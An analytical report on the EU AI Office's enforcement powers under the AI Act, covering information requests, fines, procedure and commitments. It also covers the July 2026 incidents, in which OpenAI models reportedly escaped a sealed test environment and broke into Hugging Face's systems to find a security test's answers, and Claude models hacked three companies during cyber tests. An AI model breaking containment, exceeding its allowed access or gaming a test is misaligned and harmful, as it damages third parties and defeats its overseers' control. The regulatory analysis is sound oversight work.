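Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider must keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first.

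The Commission sets the deadline for each information request. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, a provider can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission must then consider whether a delay would harm the investigation. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a provider doesn't answer at all, the Commission can send another request, after which the provider risks a fine.

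The Commission can impose that fine without proving that the model is dangerous. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". This helps a small office, because proving that a company didn't answer a question is much easier than proving that its biology tests were too weak.

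The Office loses this advantage if its questions are vague. If it asks Halden, the invented company, to describe its cyber evaluations, Halden can truthfully send 20 pages of description. If it instead asks for the complete record of every test since 1 March in which the model contacted a server outside the test environment, Halden has to send the evidence or risk a fine. Someone who knows how such tests run has to write that request, and a lawyer has to check that the Office needs everything it asks for.

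### Measures and commitments

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. So if the Office lacks the staff to test a model, it may also lack the grounds to order these measures, even when the Model Report is worrying.

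Some lawyers think these powers are weaker than they look. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. Article 93 does allow such restrictions. Scannell argues more convincingly that a restriction might not matter in practice if the model remains available on the internet.

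The Commission can also settle with a provider that offers, during a structured dialogue, to reduce a systemic risk. It can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this with EU competition law, which lets companies end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

A settlement saves the lawyers a long case but gives the evaluators more work. If Halden promises to "improve containment", nobody can check later whether it did. The Office would do better to get Halden to promise to run cyber tests only on machines without internet access, pay an outside firm to attempt an escape every three months, and send the Office the results. Someone at the Office then has to read those results for as long as the commitment lasts.

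### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare. Lawfare also gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access, but this appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets the same maximum for every offence it lists.

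The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For a weak evaluation, it has to find out what the provider's staff knew. If Halden's engineers had warned that their tests were too easy and managers released the model anyway, the Commission would have a strong case for negligence. If nobody at Halden had noticed that the tests were too easy, the Office would need an expert to explain why a competent developer should have.

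When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider has made, including those under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Office therefore has to write each technical finding so that judges with no background in AI can follow it.

### From opening a case to a decision

Chapters III and IV of the Commission's implementing regulation set out the procedure for cases that may end in a fine. The Commission can use its other powers before it opens such a case, so it can collect most of its evidence first.

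| Step | What the rules provide | Main work for the Office |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures | The Commission can act urgently, before opening a case, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach | Evaluators judge the danger quickly; lawyers draft the order |
| Opening | The Commission starts proceedings against a provider | Lawyers define the suspected breach; evaluators work out what would prove it |
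| Preliminary findings | The Commission tells the provider what it thinks the provider did wrong | Both groups tie each technical claim to a document or test result |
| Reply | The provider has at least 21 days and up to 50 pages, plus annexes | Evaluators check the technical objections; lawyers check the legal ones |
| Access to the file | The provider sees redacted documents; its named outside advisers normally see the full versions | Lawyers and paralegals check documents for trade secrets |
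| Decision | The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case | Lawyers prepare to defend the decision in court |

The regulation provides for interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, only before a case opens. Before opening a case, the Office should therefore decide whether it needs such measures, even though it keeps its powers under Article 93 afterwards.

The 50-page limit on replies only partly protects the Office's time. A reply can have 4,700 characters a page, for a total of 235,000 characters or roughly 40,000 words, and annexes of evidence don't count towards the limit. A large company can prepare for months because it knows from the Office's requests what the case is about. The Office may ignore anything that arrives late.

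Access to the file is probably the most laborious step. After the Commission issues its preliminary findings, the provider receives all the documents they mention, with other people's business secrets removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the rest of the file, under terms that forbid them from passing it on. They have a week to request that more documents be shared with the provider. If the owner of a document objects, the Commission must decide how much to disclose.

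Suppose the Commission accuses Halden of understating its model's hacking ability and relies on one of the private tests the Commission's contractors are building. Halden needs enough detail to challenge the result, but the test loses its value once Halden knows the questions. Halden has no right to see the Commission's internal documents, and the Commission can withhold other documents in exceptional circumstances. The Commission would still have to disclose enough for a fair defence, and an evaluator would have to judge how much detail would ruin the test.

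The Commission has plenty of time to bring a case. It can impose a fine within five years of the offence or, if the offence continues, within five years of the day it stops. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a dialogue or opening of a case restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time during which the EU courts are considering the Commission's decision doesn't count. If Halden committed an offence that ended in April 2027, the Commission could fine it as late as April 2037, or later if there was a court case.

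The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case. A company therefore cannot escape by delaying, but the rules also do not require an understaffed office to decide while the model is still in use.

### The breaches of July 2026

The Office's first test involved two companies that had signed the Code. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

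Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary of OpenAI's account, they had escaped from a sealed test environment and were looking for the answers to a security test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

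Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it said that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

Commission officials said on 31 July that both providers had told them about these breaches privately before going public and would send more information, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally, and they could not compel an answer until 2 August.

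A private briefing is useful, but the company chooses what to include, and the briefing does not replace an incident report. In September, after OpenAI filed an incident report about the German wiki, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they plan to take, according to The Next Web.

### The first requests, in August

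Mätzler dated the Commission's first formal requests to 24 August. They became public two days later, when a spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* reports that the Commission gave the same number on 1 September and did not name the companies.

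Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission sent the safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models. It left out others because it had already been in close dialogue with them. It sent the copyright questions to more than 30 companies.

The safety questions covered:

- protection against theft of the model, whether by people or by AI, including the security of physical infrastructure;
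- how much access the developer gives to outside evaluators, and what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how the developer monitors use of the model after release.

These are sensible subjects for a first request. Reviewers can check a company's evaluations against its Model Report, but they can't tell from the evaluation scores whether someone could steal the model or whether the company ignored an outside evaluator's advice.

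The Office sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. It chose its targets well, because it already knew about these gaps and a missing summary is easy to prove.

The Office has to review the replies it requests. If ten companies receive the safety questions and each reply takes 15 days to check, the work would take 150 days, or 6% of the AI Safety unit's estimated 2,500 review days a year. Spending three days on each of 30 copyright replies would take another 90 days, mostly of lawyers' time. An office of this size can manage one such round without much trouble, but it would struggle if every reply led to a case.

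### The October requests and the reported probes

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's breaches, including some questions from the Scientific Panel. Citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Constantin wrote that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

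In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen described the Office's requests without naming any company. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* still presented the speech as confirmation that the Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanciuc reported that in December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from both firms.

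By 6 December the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to open them, perhaps that month or in January. A request for information is a preliminary step, so the October headlines about an "investigation" were accurate only in the everyday sense of the word.

It is less clear why only these two companies appear in the reports. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators had also lost control of agents. The Office may have sent them similar questions without announcing it, or it may have considered their incidents less serious. It could also have chosen to pursue the two best-documented breaches first, which would be reasonable with a small staff.

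### Do the rules cover models under test?

To win a case about the July breaches, the Commission must first show that the AI Act covers them. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act does not address a test that was meant to stay in a sealed environment but reached someone else's servers.

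*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters and published by the think tank cep, concludes that the Hugging Face breach falls outside the Act on a narrow reading. The duty to report serious incidents covers models on the market, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. Küsters thinks this leaves a structural gap, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Aviation handles the problem better, since its independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

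The Commission reads the Act more broadly. An official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that that answer "is not enough for legal certainty." He thinks the EU needs to update the law if the exemption covers such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute rejected the idea that the Act leaves a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

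The best of the Commission's possible arguments is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already released and available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance pointed out, so Küsters' argument about an unreleased model does not cover it. OpenAI could reply that the tested version was different because its models were running with "reduced cyber refusals", as it put it in a statement quoted by Hendrix (2026) in *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*. But the Commission counts such versions as part of the same model's lifecycle, and a developer can hardly assess a released model's risks without testing it like this.

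The other model is a harder case. Even if the Commission shows that an escape counts as real-world testing, that only removes the exemption. The duties in Article 55 apply to providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. The Act defines placing on the market in terms of supplying the model commercially, and an escaped model has not been supplied to anyone in the ordinary sense. The official's reading therefore fits the wording poorly, though it may be good policy.

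The Commission could instead argue that some duties begin before release. According to a legal note by Lexis+, the Commission accepts in its question-and-answer paper that providers have to notify it of a large model in advance, document training and testing, and mitigate the sources of systemic risk. People familiar with the planned probes told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. As with incident reports, the argument is much weaker if the company never releases the model.

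The companies may also object to being fined over breaches that happened before 2 August 2026, when the article on fines began to apply. Courts are generally reluctant to allow punishment for conduct that carried no penalty at the time. The Commission could avoid this objection by focusing on later conduct, such as weak containment that continued into August or a misleading answer to an October request.

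The dispute affects the Office's capacity because it adds legal work to a case that is already technically difficult. If the Commission relies mainly on the unreleased model, its lawyers may spend years arguing about the scope of the Act before anyone examines OpenAI's containment. A case based on Sol would be narrower but would leave the Office more time to examine the evidence.

### Speed, targeting and dependence on disclosure

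The Office sent its first requests in August, when much of Brussels is on holiday, 22 days after it gained the power to do so. It must have prepared the questions in advance. It was slower to ask about the breaches. Euronews reported the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI's public admission and 73 days after the powers began.

The Office spent part of that time reviewing the voluntary documents. The Commission's preference for dialogue probably made sense at first, because OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating and a good answer would have made a formal procedure unnecessary. But the Office could have sent a request in August alongside the talks. It would then have had a legal deadline and the threat of a fine to rely on if the documents proved inadequate.

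The Office depended heavily on the companies to learn what had happened. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own but couldn't identify the source. According to Küsters, OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm, and the company noticed its agents' behaviour about two months later because unusually heavy traffic caused an outage. An official reading OpenAI's Model Reports in June could not have found a breach that OpenAI had not yet noticed.

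More reviewers would help only a little with this. Suppose only three of Anthropic's 141,000 test runs contained a break-in, and the Office had read 1,000 randomly chosen runs without missing anything. It would have had about a 2% chance of finding even one break-in. The company can search all its records automatically, so the Office gains more by requiring a search and checking how the company did it.

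The Office can apply this lesson to companies that have disclosed nothing. Anthropic found its three cases by searching for them, and another developer may have similar ones in its logs. The Office could use a formal request to ask every provider of a systemic-risk model whether it has searched, which records it checked and how it would have recognised an escape. A company that answers falsely risks a fine even if the research exemption covers the escape itself, although it might argue that the Office had no right to ask.

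A full case would take more people than a request. If each case occupied three lawyers and two evaluators for a year, the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would together take six lawyers and four evaluators. That is at least a sixth of the Regulation and Compliance unit and a tenth of the AI Safety unit. The Office could manage both cases, but probably not five or six at once.

### What happened under the Digital Services Act

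The Commission went through a similar start with the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023. It opened its first case, against X, that December, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. According to Lawfare, none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms that might have treated the law as a formality began to take it more seriously.

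If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, it will have taken four to six months, not much longer than it took with X. That would be respectable for the AI Office because, according to Lawfare, the platform team was larger and could draw on years of experience in competition law.

The cases took much longer to finish. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. At that pace, a case opened in December 2026 would finish around the end of 2028. By then, few customers would still be using the models involved, because developers replace them so quickly. A fine could still persuade companies to contain their next models better, but it would not help people exposed to the current ones.

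Commitments have sometimes worked faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about a programme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August, less than four months after opening the case. The AI Office could seek similar commitments on containment, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their own reasons to prevent another breach.

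But withdrawing a rewards programme is easy to verify, because anyone can open the app and look. The case against X was also partly about things users could see, such as the blue checkmarks it sold. Most of the evidence about an escaped agent is in a developer's private logs, so the AI Office would need to do more technical work to prove a breach and more monitoring to enforce a promise.

Cases against American companies also risk American retaliation. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate competition law, while the Trump administration's criticism of EU digital rules was growing, Soares reported. President Trump then threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. Before enforcement of the AI Act began, researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and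 resolve". The Google fine suggests that the Commission is willing to penalise American companies, but the AI Office only prepares the AI Act cases, and the commissioners who decide them also have to consider trade.
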